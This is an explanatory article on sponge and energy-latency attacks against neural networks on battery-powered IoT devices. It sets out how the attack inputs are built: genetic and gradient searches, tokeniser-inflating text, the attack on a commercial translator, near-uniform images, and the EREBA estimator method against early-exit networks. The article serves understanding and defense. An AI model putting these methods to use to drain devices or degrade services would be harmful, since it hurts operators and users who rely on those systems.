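# Sponge attacks and poisoned training that raise the energy use of AI on IoT devices

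## Why does energy matter to the security of a small AI device?

A sponge attack makes a neural network spend more energy or time on an answer, often without changing the answer. A neural network is a program that learns from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph of a leaf, into an output, such as the name of a plant disease. An attacker can give the network a specially crafted input, or tamper beforehand with its training or with the numbers stored in the finished model. On a server, the extra work raises the electricity bill and slows the service, while a battery-powered device runs out of power sooner.

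The Internet of Things (IoT) is a loose name for objects and sensors with a processor and a network connection. Many of these small devices now run a neural network on board. A wristband classifies its wearer's movements, a camera at a bird feeder identifies the species of each visitor, and a keyword spotter detects one spoken word before it wakes a larger system. The survey *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (2026) lists the usual parts of such a device as a battery, a power-management unit, sensors, a microcontroller (processor and memory on one cheap chip) and a radio. The power-management unit tracks the battery's charge and controls the duty cycle, the pattern of short active periods and long sleeps.

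### Where the battery's energy goes

Engineers often run the AI model on the device to save energy. Karic, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Overhead in Sensor Nodes*, measured camera and microphone nodes built around the ESP32-S3, a common microcontroller. Sending a 20-kilobyte photograph over a cellular network took about 591 microwatt-hours (µWh, millionths of a watt-hour). When the node classified a leaf photograph on the device and sent only the label over LoRaWAN, a low-power long-range radio network, the energy for the whole cycle fell by a factor of 4.2.

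The table splits up what remains, for the plant-disease camera and for a microphone that recognises one bird's song.

| Step | Camera node (µWh) | Microphone node (µWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a photo, or recording two seconds of sound | 31.2 | 77.0 |
| Loading the model, preparing the data, reading out the label | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Running the network | 47.1 | 0.24 |
| Sending the label over LoRaWAN (middle range setting) | 66.0 | 66.0 |
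| One hour of sleep | 37.5 | 37.5 |

Of the two devices in the table, the camera is much more vulnerable to an attacker who can only make the network work harder. Its network uses nearly a third of the energy in an active cycle. The microphone node's network uses almost no energy, because most of it goes to recording the sound and turning it into frequency features. Even a tenfold rise in that network's energy use would add less than 2% to the cycle's total.

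How often the device wakes matters at least as much. Karic and colleagues estimate that a 12.95 watt-hour lithium cell would power a camera taking one picture a day for about 25 years, but a microphone triggered every 15 seconds for only 11 days. Many products have far smaller batteries, such as the CR2032 coin cell, which *Battery draining attacks against edge computing nodes in IoT networks* (Smith, Palin and colleagues, 2020) lists among the usual IoT batteries and which holds roughly a nineteenth of that energy.

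### The energy equation

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, the paper that introduced the attack, start from the physics of a chip. In simplified form:

Energy = (static power + dynamic power) × time

Dynamic power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Static power is the power the chip leaks whenever it is on, even when idle. Dynamic power is the power it draws as its transistors switch. Activity is the share of the circuit that switches in a typical clock cycle, and frequency is the number of cycles per second. Capacitance measures how much charge the circuit must move at a given voltage each time it switches.

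The chip's designer sets the capacitance, and the device's power management sets the voltage and frequency. An attacker who controls only the data or the model can still influence activity and time, because more arithmetic and memory traffic raise the chip's activity, keep it running longer, or both. Shumailov and colleagues note that temperature and frequency can also shift as a side effect, since a hot chip leaks more current and may slow its clock, but their attack works directly through activity and time.

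A slower clock offers limited protection against attacks that raise energy use. At a fixed voltage, slowing the clock doesn't change the dynamic energy of a given computation, because the number of clock ticks stays the same. The computation also takes longer, and the device draws static power the whole time.

### Why zeros save energy

Two inputs of the same size may take different amounts of energy to process, depending on what happens inside the network. A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight set during training, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function. The result, called the neuron's activation, becomes an input to the next layer.

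The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If four neurons have the sums −1.2, 0.7, −0.3 and 2.0, their activations after ReLU are 0, 0.7, 0 and 2.0. Activation sparsity is the share of activations that are exactly zero, which here is one half.

If those four activations feed three neurons in the next layer, each neuron needs four multiplications, for a total of 12. Six of these multiply a weight by zero, so their results are known in advance. A zero-skipping accelerator, a chip that skips such multiplications, performs only the other six.

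Skipping a calculation can also avoid a memory read, which may save more energy than avoiding the arithmetic. For their simulated accelerator, Shumailov and colleagues assumed that a multiplication uses 3.7 picojoules and that fetching one 32-bit number from external memory uses 1,950 picojoules.

The usual measure of the saving is the energy ratio, which is the energy used with zero-skipping divided by the energy used without it. If only multiplications used energy, the ratio in the example would be 6/12, or 0.5. An attacker who raises the two zeros to 0.01 forces the device to do all 12 multiplications, which raises the ratio to 1. The sums in the next layer hardly change, so the network can use more energy and still give the same answer.

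In this example, the attack can at most double the layer's energy use, because by then no zeros remain. It also needs a chip that skips zeros. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, that the standard software for graphics processors generally does not skip scattered zeros. Hardware that does not skip them performs all 12 multiplications for every input, attacked or not. Measurements are needed to establish which small chips skip zeros.

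### An attack on availability

Security engineers traditionally consider three properties of a system: confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning in a similar way. An integrity attack makes the model give wrong answers, as when a sticker on the bird feeder causes the camera to name the wrong species. A confidentiality attack, which NIST calls a "privacy compromise", extracts secrets such as the training photographs or the model's weights. An availability attack stops people from getting timely and reliable service. Energy attacks are availability attacks because they can drain the camera's battery, leaving it unable to identify birds.

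Most research on attacks against neural networks has concerned integrity, and operators accordingly watch whether the answers are right. As Gu and colleagues point out, a monitor that checks only accuracy may miss an attack whose main effect is extra computation.

### Older ways to drain a battery

Battery-draining attacks are older than AI on small devices. In *The Resurrecting Duckling*, Stajano and Anderson considered a wireless thermometer that sleeps most of the time and listens for radio signals only every few seconds or minutes. Anyone in range could keep sending it legitimate-looking requests until the battery ran out. They called this the "sleep deprivation torture attack" and observed that the attacker can then walk away and leave the victim disabled. Ordinary denial of service usually lasts only as long as the attacker keeps it up.

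*Denial-of-Service Attacks on Battery-powered Mobile Computers* (Martin, Hsiao and colleagues, 2004) estimates how much an attacker can shorten a device's battery life. If D is the fraction of time the device is active and R is the ratio of its active power to its sleep power, its battery life relative to a device that never wakes is 1/(1 − D + R × D). Reported values of R for handheld computers of the time ranged from 30 to 280, and a typical D was 0.0035, or about ten half-minute uses a day. An attacker who keeps the device awake raises D to 1. The paper concludes that this cuts battery life by a factor of 30 to 280, but the comparison is with a device that always sleeps. Compared with ordinary use at D = 0.0035, the formula gives a factor of about 27 to 142.

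Most later attacks keep a device awake or its radio busy in new ways. *Are Home Security Systems Reliable?* (2023) describes one against Z-Wave, a radio standard for home automation. Some Z-Wave devices sleep but listen for a wake-up beam. The attacker sends the beam, then a stream of packets that appear to come from another device on the network. Other sensors don't respond to beams and wake on a schedule, so the attacker has to wait. The Ring contact sensor, for instance, wakes every 71 minutes to report its battery level, and the attack can start then.

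Smith and colleagues describe attacks on networks in which sensors relay each other's messages. In a "hello flood", a malicious node keeps asking to join and its neighbours keep replying. In a "vampire" attack, packets travel by needlessly long routes or in loops, and every node on the way uses energy to relay them by radio. The researchers compared such attacks in a simulator, so their results are a better guide to which attacks are worse than to how long a real battery would last. Malicious software can also raise energy use. *Robust and energy-aware detection of Mirai botnet for future 6G-enabled IoT networks* (Alwaisi, Kumar and Soderi, 2026) cites studies in which devices infected with Mirai, a program that uses them to attack others, drew up to 30% more power than normal.

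The closest precursor to the sponge attack is Martin and colleagues' "benign" power attack, in which the attacker feeds pathological data to a valid program. They made an animated image from identical frames, so it looked like a still picture. A laptop drew 18.4 watts to display it, compared with 10.2 watts for a real still picture, and a handheld computer drew 1.15 watts compared with 0.43. Their "malignant" attack, which alters the program itself, is a precursor to tampering with a model.

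Attacking the neural network mainly helps an attacker avoid detection, because the signs of older attacks can be missing. The device still wakes on schedule, takes one photograph of the usual size and sends one plausible label, but it does more arithmetic in between. Limits on the number or size of requests, the standard defense against flooding, therefore do little. Sleep deprivation attacks can drain the battery much faster, however. They can cut battery life by a factor of 100 or more, whereas losing every zero in the small example above only doubles the work in one layer.

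### Two questions to keep apart

Gu and colleagues distinguish why a computation uses more energy from how an attacker triggers the increase. The network may produce fewer zeros, so the hardware can skip fewer calculations. It may also perform more steps for some inputs than for others, as when an object detector has to sort through thousands of candidate boxes instead of a hundred.

An attacker can raise a device's energy use through an input, the training process or the stored weights. A sponge example is a single input crafted to use more energy, while sponge poisoning tampers with training so that every later input uses more. Both can reduce the number of zeros in the model's calculations, which gives the chip the same kind of extra work, but the remedies differ. A sponge example wastes energy only when someone presents it, whereas a poisoned model keeps wasting energy until someone repairs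 or replaces it.

Attackers also differ in what they know:

- A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and weights, and can calculate which changes to an input will produce more nonzero activations.
- A black-box attacker knows neither, but can send inputs, measure the time or energy each one takes, and build new inputs from the costliest.
- A blind attacker cannot even measure. All that remains is to reuse inputs that proved expensive on some other model and hope that they carry over.

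This division follows Shumailov and colleagues. NIST also counts the blind attacker as black-box, and uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's structure but not its weights. White-box results show how much harm a fully informed attacker could do, but they are weaker evidence of what an outsider could do to a sealed product.

### Measuring the damage

The amplification factor is the energy, time or number of operations used under attack, divided by the same measure for comparable ordinary use. Martin's disguised animation had a factor of 1.8 on the laptop and 2.7 on the handheld. Gu and colleagues use a stricter definition, dividing the attacking input's figure by the median figure for a set of ordinary inputs, matched for model, hardware and settings. If the attacker made the input by altering a normal one, the unaltered original is the right comparison. The three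 measures need not rise together. For example, a chip that spends most of its time waiting for memory may perform many more multiplications and finish only slightly later.

The amplification factor also depends on how much of the device's energy use is counted. Suppose an attack doubled the energy used by the neural network in the camera node, from 47.1 to 94.2 µWh. The factor would be 2 for the network alone, but about 1.3 for the whole active cycle, which includes the camera and radio. Karic and colleagues estimate battery life by dividing the usable charge by the average power, including sleep. By that method, the attack would shorten the battery life of a camera that wakes once an hour from 5.9 years to about 4.7. A camera that wakes once a day would lose about a year out of 25.

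## How can one input make a network use more energy?

Shumailov and colleagues put *Sponge Examples* online in June 2020 and published it at a security conference the following year. They investigated whether two inputs of the same size could make a network use very different amounts of energy. They held the size constant because a longer text or a bigger photograph takes more work, and they kept every pixel within its normal range. They called the difference in energy use between the average input and the most energy-intensive one the "energy gap". The attacker in the study can send the target unlimited inputs but can't access the hardware or change its settings.

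The researchers opened the gap in two ways, with extra calculations and with fewer zeros.

### More tokens from the same number of letters

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed dictionary. The dictionary can't hold every word, so it holds common words and common fragments, and the tokeniser builds unfamiliar words from the fragments. A sentence full of unusual words therefore becomes a longer list of tokens than an ordinary sentence of similar length.

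Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "athazagoraphobia", the fear of being forgotten. With a common English dictionary, this 16-letter word becomes 4 tokens: *ath*, *az*, *agor* and *aphobia*. Mistyped by one letter as "athazagoraphpbia", it becomes 7 tokens: *ath*, *az*, *agor*, *aph*, *p*, *bi* and *a*. An attacker willing to send gibberish can type "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/", which is also 16 characters long but becomes 16 tokens.

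A translation model then works through a loop:

1. The tokeniser turns the text into tokens.
2. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it.
3. The model computes the next token of the translation from all the input tokens and all the output tokens so far.
4. If the new token is the special one that marks the end, the model stops. Otherwise it goes back to step 3.

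The length of the input doesn't fix the number of trips around this loop. The model goes on until it produces the end token or runs into a limit that someone has set. The study puts the cost of the loop at roughly

input tokens × output tokens × size of the input embeddings × size of the output embeddings

The model's designer normally fixes the embedding sizes, so the attacker can change only the first two terms. By this rule, going from 4 input tokens to 7 multiplies the work by 1.75 if the translation stays the same length. If the odd input also makes the model produce 40 output tokens instead of 4, the work becomes 17.5 times as large.

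Few of the small devices in the previous section run such a loop. A camera's classifier usually crops or scales every photograph to one fixed size and returns one label, so it does the same number of calculations for every picture. Object detectors and networks with early exits are exceptions. The study therefore attacked image classifiers by removing zeros from the activations, since the number of zeros depends on the picture. Researchers often report the density of the activations, which is the share that are not zero. A sponge image produces unusually high density.

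### Breeding expensive inputs

The study's first search method is a genetic algorithm, which treats inputs as a population and breeds them for cost.

1. Start with a pool of random inputs, either strings of text or images.
2. Run each one through the model and score it by the energy or time it takes.
3. Keep the most expensive 10% as parents.
4. Combine pairs of parents. For text, join the left half of one to the right half of the other. For images, take some pixels from each parent according to a random mask.
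5. Change some of the words or pixels at random, and return to step 2.

A black-box attacker can run this search because an outsider can measure the score. A white-box attacker can replace the measurement with a noise-free estimate calculated from the number of operations. Shumailov and colleagues found that energy was a steadier score than time, because the time a graphics card takes depends on the card's current state.

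On text, the search began to put backslashes between letters, which breaks words into more tokens. Joining two halves sometimes left two ordinary letters side by side and lost a token, so the researchers made the algorithm randomly swap the halves.

In the image searches, randomising every pixel slightly pushed promising images back towards random noise, which produces low density in an image network. So the researchers changed only 1% of the pixels at a time. They also kept at least 20 kinds of picture in the pool, because density depends a lot on what a picture shows. With a pool of 1,000 inputs, most of the text searches levelled off within 100 generations.

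### Following the gradient

A white-box attacker can work out how a small change to each pixel would affect every activation, and can then adjust all the pixels at once. For this the study used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, to make the following quantity as small as possible:

−(‖a₁‖₂ + ‖a₂‖₂ + … )

Here a₁ is the list of activations in the first layer, a₂ the list in the second, and so on. The symbol ‖a‖₂ means the square root of the sum of the squares of the activations in a list, which measures how large they are overall. Minimising the total makes the activations larger because of the minus sign. The method works on images but not on text, because it relies on tiny changes to the input and a letter can't change by a tiny amount.

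Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) argue in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* that this formula measures the wrong thing. A chip that skips zeros saves energy according to how many activations are zero, regardless of the size of the others. The four activations from the earlier example, 0, 0.7, 0 and 2.0, have an overall size of 2.12 by this measure. Doubling the last one to 4.0 raises the measure to 4.06, but the chip does no extra work because both zeros are still there. Raising the two zeros to 0.01 instead doubles the multiplications from 6 to 12, yet the measure stays at 2.12.

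Pushing activations up can still lift some neurons above zero as a side effect, and it did in the study's own tests. But the objection matters if this search finds only images that raise energy use slightly, because a better search might find images that raise it more.

### Results on text

Shumailov and colleagues ran the white-box genetic search against seven language models and tasks. The table shows energy and time on a desktop graphics card, as multiples of the values for natural text of the same length.

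| Task | Characters | Random text, energy | Sponge, energy | Sponge, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 15 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 0.92 |
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 50 | 1.86 | 2.06 | 1.27 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 15 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 50 | 1.95 | 2.16 | 1.30 |
| What does the pronoun refer to? | 50 | 13.50 | 26.64 | 20.56 |
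| English to French | 15 | 2.72 | 4.32 | 3.89 |
| English to German (2016 data) | 15 | 1.55 | 27.84 | 24.18 |
| English to German (2018 model) | 15 | 1.36 | 30.81 | 26.49 |
| English to Russian | 15 | 2.76 | 26.43 | 22.85 |

The first two tasks are short classifications, in which the model reads text and returns a label. Only the number of input tokens can grow, and energy use rises by a factor of 1.1 to 2.2. On 15-character inputs, the graphics card finished slightly sooner while using more energy, although the researchers warn that such brief runs are hard to measure. The pronoun task is also a classification, but its energy use rises far more, so returning only a label doesn't guarantee a small effect.

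An input can also make the translators produce long outputs, and the search found inputs that raised energy use about 30-fold. The 2018 English–German model used 28 joules to translate a natural sentence of 15 characters and 875 joules to translate the sponge input.

On the two short classification tasks, random strings use almost as much energy as sponge examples, so an attacker gains little by searching for better inputs. On translation into German, random strings raise energy use by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.6, and most of the increase from sponge examples comes from the search. The researchers describe random text as a form of "barrage jamming", the radio tactic of flooding a channel with noise. The Light Blue Touchpaper post *How to jam neural networks* announced the work.

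The best-known attack was on Microsoft's Azure translator, a commercial service whose workings the researchers didn't know. They evolved a pool of 500 texts, each exactly 50 characters long, over 50 generations, selecting those that took longest to translate. In each of four runs, the slowest responses reached several seconds. The largest increase was from an average of about 1 millisecond for natural text to about 6 seconds, or 6,000 times. Some of the 50-character inputs produced translations thousands of characters long. The researchers paid for the service, made about 200,000 requests, ran the attack at night, and told Microsoft about the weakness.

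The factor of 6,000 compares Azure's slowest response with an average one, which took 1 millisecond. That baseline is surprisingly short, since natural sentences took the researchers' own graphics card roughly 50 to 250 milliseconds. They suspected that Azure stored earlier answers, because it sometimes responded almost at once to inputs that had been slow before. This storage may also have shortened the baseline and so inflated the factor. The researchers couldn't observe Azure's energy use, so their suggestion that it also rose by a factor in the thousands is an inference from the response time.

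### Reusing an attack on another model

To test what a blind attacker could do, Shumailov and colleagues evolved sponge examples on one English–German translator and sent them to three others, including translators into French and Russian. Energy per input rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. A white-box attack on the original translator, also run for 100 generations, raised it by a factor of 34 to 41. The attack probably loses most of its strength in transfer because inputs that stop one translator from ending its output don't stop another, though they still produce extra input tokens.

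Changing the hardware mattered much less. The same transferred sentences had broadly similar effects on a server processor, a desktop graphics card and a simulated accelerator. This mechanism makes the computation itself longer, so it doesn't depend on a special feature of the hardware, as the one based on zeros does. The study didn't test a microcontroller.

Sponge images also transferred between networks, but their effect was small to begin with. When images made for one of eight image networks were run on another, the density differed from that of natural photographs by at most about two percentage points. On MobileNet, a network designed for battery-powered phones, sponge images made for other networks produced slightly lower density than natural photographs did.

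### Results on images, and the ceiling

For seven common image classifiers, the better of the two searches raised the energy needed to process a single image by only 2.1 to 3.6% over natural photographs. These figures come from a simulated zero-skipping accelerator, because the differences were too small to detect on a graphics card, whose readings varied by more than 15%. On an ordinary server processor, MobileNet used about 1.5% more energy on sponge images. To be confident that this difference was real, the researchers had to let the processor's temperature settle over about 30,000 images and then take at least 100 readings for each kind of image.

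Some natural photographs make a network use nearly as much energy as sponges do. For the network ResNet-18, pictures of greenhouses and howler monkeys had the highest density, and pictures of wings and spotlights the lowest. Much the same categories led to high energy use on other networks. An attacker could therefore send ordinary photographs of greenhouses instead of searching for sponges.

Even a perfect search would soon reach a limit, which follows from the energy ratio. Let *D* be the energy an image takes on a chip that skips nothing. If the clean energy ratio is *r*, an ordinary image takes *r* × *D* with zero-skipping. An attacker who removes every zero pushes the energy up to *D*, and no further. The largest possible amplification is therefore

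*D* / (*r* × *D*) = 1/*r*

Cinà and colleagues measured a clean ratio of 0.749 for ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. An attack on the zeros can therefore raise that network's energy use to at most 1.34 times its normal level. The limit is higher when the chip saves more energy on ordinary inputs. It is 1.59 times for VGG16, a larger network, which was trained on photographs of celebrities' faces and had a clean ratio of 0.627.

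Applied to the original study, the same formula shows how much of the available room the sponge images used.

| Network | Ratio, natural photos | Ratio, best sponge | Increase achieved | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.871 | 0.899 | 3.1% | 15% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.839 | 0.857 | 2.2% | 19% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.755 | 0.783 | 3.6% | 32% |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.711 | 0.726 | 2.2% | 41% |
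| MobileNetV2 | 0.821 | 0.844 | 2.9% | 22% |

The attack closed about a fifth of the gap between ordinary use and the ceiling on ResNet-18, and about a twentieth on DenseNet-161. The true ceiling is a little lower than the last column shows, because some neurons stay at zero for every image. Shumailov and colleagues calculated that no image can bring DenseNet-161's density above 81%.

ResNet-18 has a ratio of 0.871 here and 0.749 in the work of Cinà and colleagues, which gives ceilings of 15% and 34%. The two teams trained the network on different pictures. To know a product's exposure, an engineer has to measure the finished model, since knowing which network it uses isn't enough.

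### Plain images as sponges

Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, found that the images these searches produce consisted mostly of single-colour areas, and that the natural photographs with the highest density did too. They traced the effect to three steps that most image networks repeat many times.

The network first performs convolution, sliding small pattern detectors over the image. A flat surface has no edges or texture, so each detector's responses stay close to zero. A detailed image produces some strongly positive responses and some strongly negative ones.

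The second is batch normalisation, which rescales each detector's responses with numbers fixed during training:

output = γ × (response − mean) / spread + β

The third is ReLU, which turns negative outputs into zeros. When γ is positive, a response stays nonzero after ReLU if it is greater than mean − β × spread / γ. For example, if the mean is 0, the spread is 1, γ is 1 and β is 0.2, the threshold is −0.2. A flat image with responses of −0.05, −0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 produces no zeros because all four are above the threshold. A detailed image with responses of −1.5, −0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 produces two zeros because −1.5 and −0.6 are below it.

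With a threshold of +0.2, every response to the flat image would instead become zero. The attack works on average because negative thresholds were more common in the networks Müller and Quiring examined.

An attacker can use nearly uniform images, which take very little computation to generate. Each image is a single shade with a trace of random noise. The noise makes each image different, because a system could easily spot the same image arriving repeatedly. On ResNet-18, these images reached a density after ReLU of 0.710, compared with 0.592 for ordinary photographs, 0.668 for the genetic search and 0.672 for the gradient search. The nearly uniform images produced the highest density on three of the seven networks and came close to the best on most of the others.

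The older searches needed 23 to 136 minutes per image, while a plain image takes practically no time. Using plain images therefore overcomes one of Cinà and colleagues' objections to sponge examples, that finding a new one for every query takes too much computing to be practical.

Plain images are also useful to an attacker who doesn't know which network a device runs, since nearly all these networks repeat the same three steps. When Müller and Quiring ranked 50,000 photographs by density on each network, the rankings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.64, where 1 means identical order. A device could also meet such pictures without an attacker, for instance if its camera mostly faces the sky or open water. Retraining can help slightly in that case. Fine-tuning ResNet-18 on about 2,500 fairly uniform photographs raised sparsity on similar pictures by 4.5%.

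Müller and Quiring measured density rather than energy, and a large change in density after ReLU changes energy only slightly. In the original study, the gradient search on ResNet-18 raised the number of nonzero activations after ReLU by 15% but raised energy by only 3.1%. The convolution and normalisation steps between ReLUs almost never output an exact zero, so the chip can't save much energy on them, whatever the input.

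The same analysis suggests why stronger attacks are difficult with images. The input mainly affects the first few layers, and its effect shrinks in deeper ones. Different detectors also respond to different patterns, and no single image can activate all of them.

### Attacking the zeros directly

The strongest claim for images comes from Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan (2020), in *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*, who developed their "sparsity attack" at about the same time as the original sponge work. It starts from a real photograph and changes it slightly. The attacker minimises

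(estimated number of zeros) + *c* × (penalty for a changed label)

while keeping the total change to the picture under a fixed limit. The first term is close to what the chip's energy depends on, which avoids the objection to the L-BFGS formula. The second keeps the network's answer the same, whether or not that answer was right. After each round of adjustments the algorithm checks the label. If it has changed, the algorithm raises *c* to protect the label more strongly, and if it hasn't, it lowers *c* and goes after more zeros.

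Krithivasan and colleagues cut sparsity in four networks by a factor of 1.16 to 1.82 with no loss of accuracy. The networks then took 1.12 to 1.59 times as long to run on a zero-skipping accelerator. For VGG16 on the Cnvlutin accelerator design, they estimate that a self-driving car with 600 milliseconds to react would process 21 frames instead of 30.

They also report that the energy-delay product, which is energy multiplied by running time, rose 1.18 to 1.99 times. If the largest increases in this product (1.99 times) and in running time (1.59 times) belong to the same network, its energy use rose about 1.25 times (1.99 divided by 1.59) rather than nearly doubling.

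Even 1.25 is far more than the few percent in the original study. Part of the difference is that between 48% and 74% of these networks' activations were zero before the attack, so an attacker had more zeros to remove. On ResNet-18 in the original study, about 40% of the activations after ReLU were zero, but only 13% of activations across the whole network were.

*Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) compares the rival methods on the same two networks. The table shows the change in estimated energy relative to ordinary test images for three of the paper's four combinations of network and data. Tiny ImageNet is a cut-down version of ImageNet, the large photograph collection used in the earlier image tests.

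| Input | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge image, gradient search | +0.1% | −5.3% | −0.6% |
| Sponge image, genetic search | +1.3% | +1.7% | −0.1% |
| Plain image | +2.2% | +3.1% | −1.3% |
| Sparsity attack | +0.2% | +0.1% | +0.8% |

Plain images, which take the least computation to make, worked best on ResNet-18, where they raised energy use by 2 to 3%. On MobileNetV2, they lowered energy use with CIFAR-10 and raised it by about 0.5% with Tiny ImageNet. The gradient search often produced images that took less energy to process than ordinary photographs, which might be expected because its formula rewards the size of activations instead of their number.

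The comparison is a less convincing test of the sparsity attack. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list no public code for it. In their version, accuracy on MobileNetV2 fell from 94% to 21%, although the original attack rejects any image that changes the label. They also used networks with fewer zeros to remove. Their weak results suggest that the original large figures don't carry over to the networks engineers commonly use, but don't refute those figures for sparser networks.

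Other attempts to repeat the image results have had mixed success. Müller and Quiring rebuilt both of the original searches and got densities within 0.04 of the published ones on average. Lintelo and colleagues (2024), whose SkipSponge attack edits a model's weights, could not reproduce the original image results, which were at most about 3%.

A 3% rise in a network's energy use would hardly affect a battery. The network in the plant-disease camera from the previous section uses 47.1 of the 149.7 µWh in each active cycle. If the camera had a chip that skips zeros, a 3% rise would add 1.4 µWh, or just under 1% of the cycle's energy. If the network had a clean ratio of 0.749, an attack that removed every zero would add about 16 µWh, or 11%, but no one has come near that with a single picture on a network of this kind.

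## What happens when the amount of computation depends on the input?

An ordinary image classifier does the same number of calculations for every picture, so an attacker can remove only the energy savings the chip gets from zeros. Engineers design some networks to do less work on easy inputs, and an attacker can remove that saving too by making an easy input look hard. Object detectors are vulnerable because they sort through candidate boxes after the network has run, and this work grows steeply with the number of boxes.

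### Networks that stop early or skip layers

Extra layers make a network more accurate but increase the computation it needs. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, give the example of a 56-layer ResNet, which improved accuracy on ImageNet by 19% over the 8-layer AlexNet but needed four times the computation. Most pictures don't need the extra layers. When the researchers added early exits to VGG-16, the network could classify 90% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly at the first one.

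An early-exit network has small classifiers attached at several points. Each one computes a probability for every label from the activations at that point. If the highest probability, called the confidence, reaches a threshold, the device reports that label and stops. Some designs instead stop when the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, is low enough.

A skip-layer network runs to the end but leaves out some of the layers in between. This works in networks built from residual blocks, which add their result to their input, so if the device skips a block, the input passes unchanged to the next one. BlockDrop uses a second network to choose which blocks to run, while SkipNet bases the choice on the previous layer's activations. SkipNet roughly halves the average computation on CIFAR-10 and still labels about 94% of images correctly.

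Early-exit networks suit battery-powered devices because battery life depends on the average energy used per picture, and most pictures are easy. The network can also be split between the device and a server, so that the server processes only the difficult pictures. In both cases, the designer has to choose how confident the network must be before it stops early. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong answers but sends more pictures through the whole network.

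### A network with three exits

Suppose the camera at the bird feeder distinguishes three species and stops computing as soon as it assigns one of them a probability of at least 0.9. The figures in this table are invented.

| Exit | Work done by this point (million operations) | Ordinary pictures that stop here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 70% |
| 2 | 25 | 20% |
| 3 | 50 | 10% |

The average picture takes 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.1 × 50 = 17 million operations, about a third of the full cost. An attacker now alters a photograph of a robin:

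1. Without the attack, exit 1 gives robin 0.94, sparrow 0.04 and crow 0.02. The camera stops after 10 million operations.
2. With a slight change to the pixels, exit 1 gives 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. No species reaches 0.9, so the camera continues.
3. Exit 2 gives 0.38, 0.32 and 0.30, and the camera continues again.
4. Exit 3 is the last one and has no threshold. The camera reports a robin, the likeliest of the three, after 50 million operations.

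The answer is the same, but the picture has taken five times as much work as before and 2.9 times as much as an average picture. The attack can't go further, because the network has no more layers to run. If ordinary inputs avoid a share *s* of the full computation, the largest possible amplification over the average is

1 / (1 − *s*)

Here *s* is 0.66, which gives 2.9 again. For SkipNet, which saves about half, the limit is 2. Removing every zero from the ResNet-18 in the previous section could multiply its energy use by at most 1.34, so an attack can raise energy use by a much larger factor on adaptive networks. That factor can be larger when the design saves more energy on ordinary inputs.

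Any design that saves work by inspecting the input has the same weakness. The survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues lists attacks on image networks that discard unimportant parts of a picture, on networks that use fewer bits for easy values, and on networks that take larger steps through a calculation when they can.

### ILFO and EREBA

*ILFO* (Haque and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first attack on the energy use of adaptive networks. The attack needs white-box access because it uses the network's internal values as a stand-in for energy use and alters the input image to change them. With very little added noise, it restored up to 100% of the operations that the networks normally save. This figure counts operations and doesn't measure the effect on a battery.

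An outsider can't see the values inside a network. Haque, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2022), in *EREBA*, developed an attack for someone who can send pictures to a device and read how much energy each one takes:

1. Run each picture through the target 20 times, discard readings more than 50% above the median, and average the rest.
2. Train a second network, the estimator, to predict this energy figure from the picture alone.
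3. Alter a new picture so that the estimator predicts a higher figure, while keeping the change small.
4. Send the altered picture to the real target.

Step 3 is possible because the attacker built the estimator and can follow its gradient, whatever the target looks like inside. The attacker minimises

‖δ‖ − *c* × estimate(*x* + δ)

where *x* is the original picture, δ is the change to it, and *c* sets how much visible alteration the attacker will accept in return for more energy. For an attacker who doesn't care how the picture looks, EREBA can drop the first term and generate coloured noise.

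Haque and colleagues measured energy on a Jetson TX2, a small computer with a graphics processor, far more powerful than a microcontroller. The table shows the average energy per picture as a multiple of the average for the original photographs. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories. The last column shows the result for the distortion that used the most energy, out of dozens of everyday ones such as fog, blur and low contrast.

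| Network and data | Slightly altered photo | Noise image | Costliest everyday distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockDrop, CIFAR-10 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| BranchyNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| RANet, CIFAR-10 | 9.9 | 19.5 | 15.8 |
| BlockDrop, CIFAR-100 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| BranchyNet, CIFAR-100 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| RANet, CIFAR-100 | 12.1 | 5.8 | 0.7 |

The early-exit networks BranchyNet and RANet are affected much more than BlockDrop, which skips blocks. BranchyNet has only two possible amounts of computation and RANet has eight, compared with 254 for BlockDrop, so a small change can move either early-exit network from a path that needs very little computation to one that needs a great deal.

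On CIFAR-10, RANet uses more energy on a blurred photograph than on one altered by EREBA. A smeared lens could therefore raise the energy use of a device running RANet as much as an attacker could. On CIFAR-100, though, everyday distortions lowered RANet's energy use, because the network often misclassified the distorted images with high confidence and stopped early.

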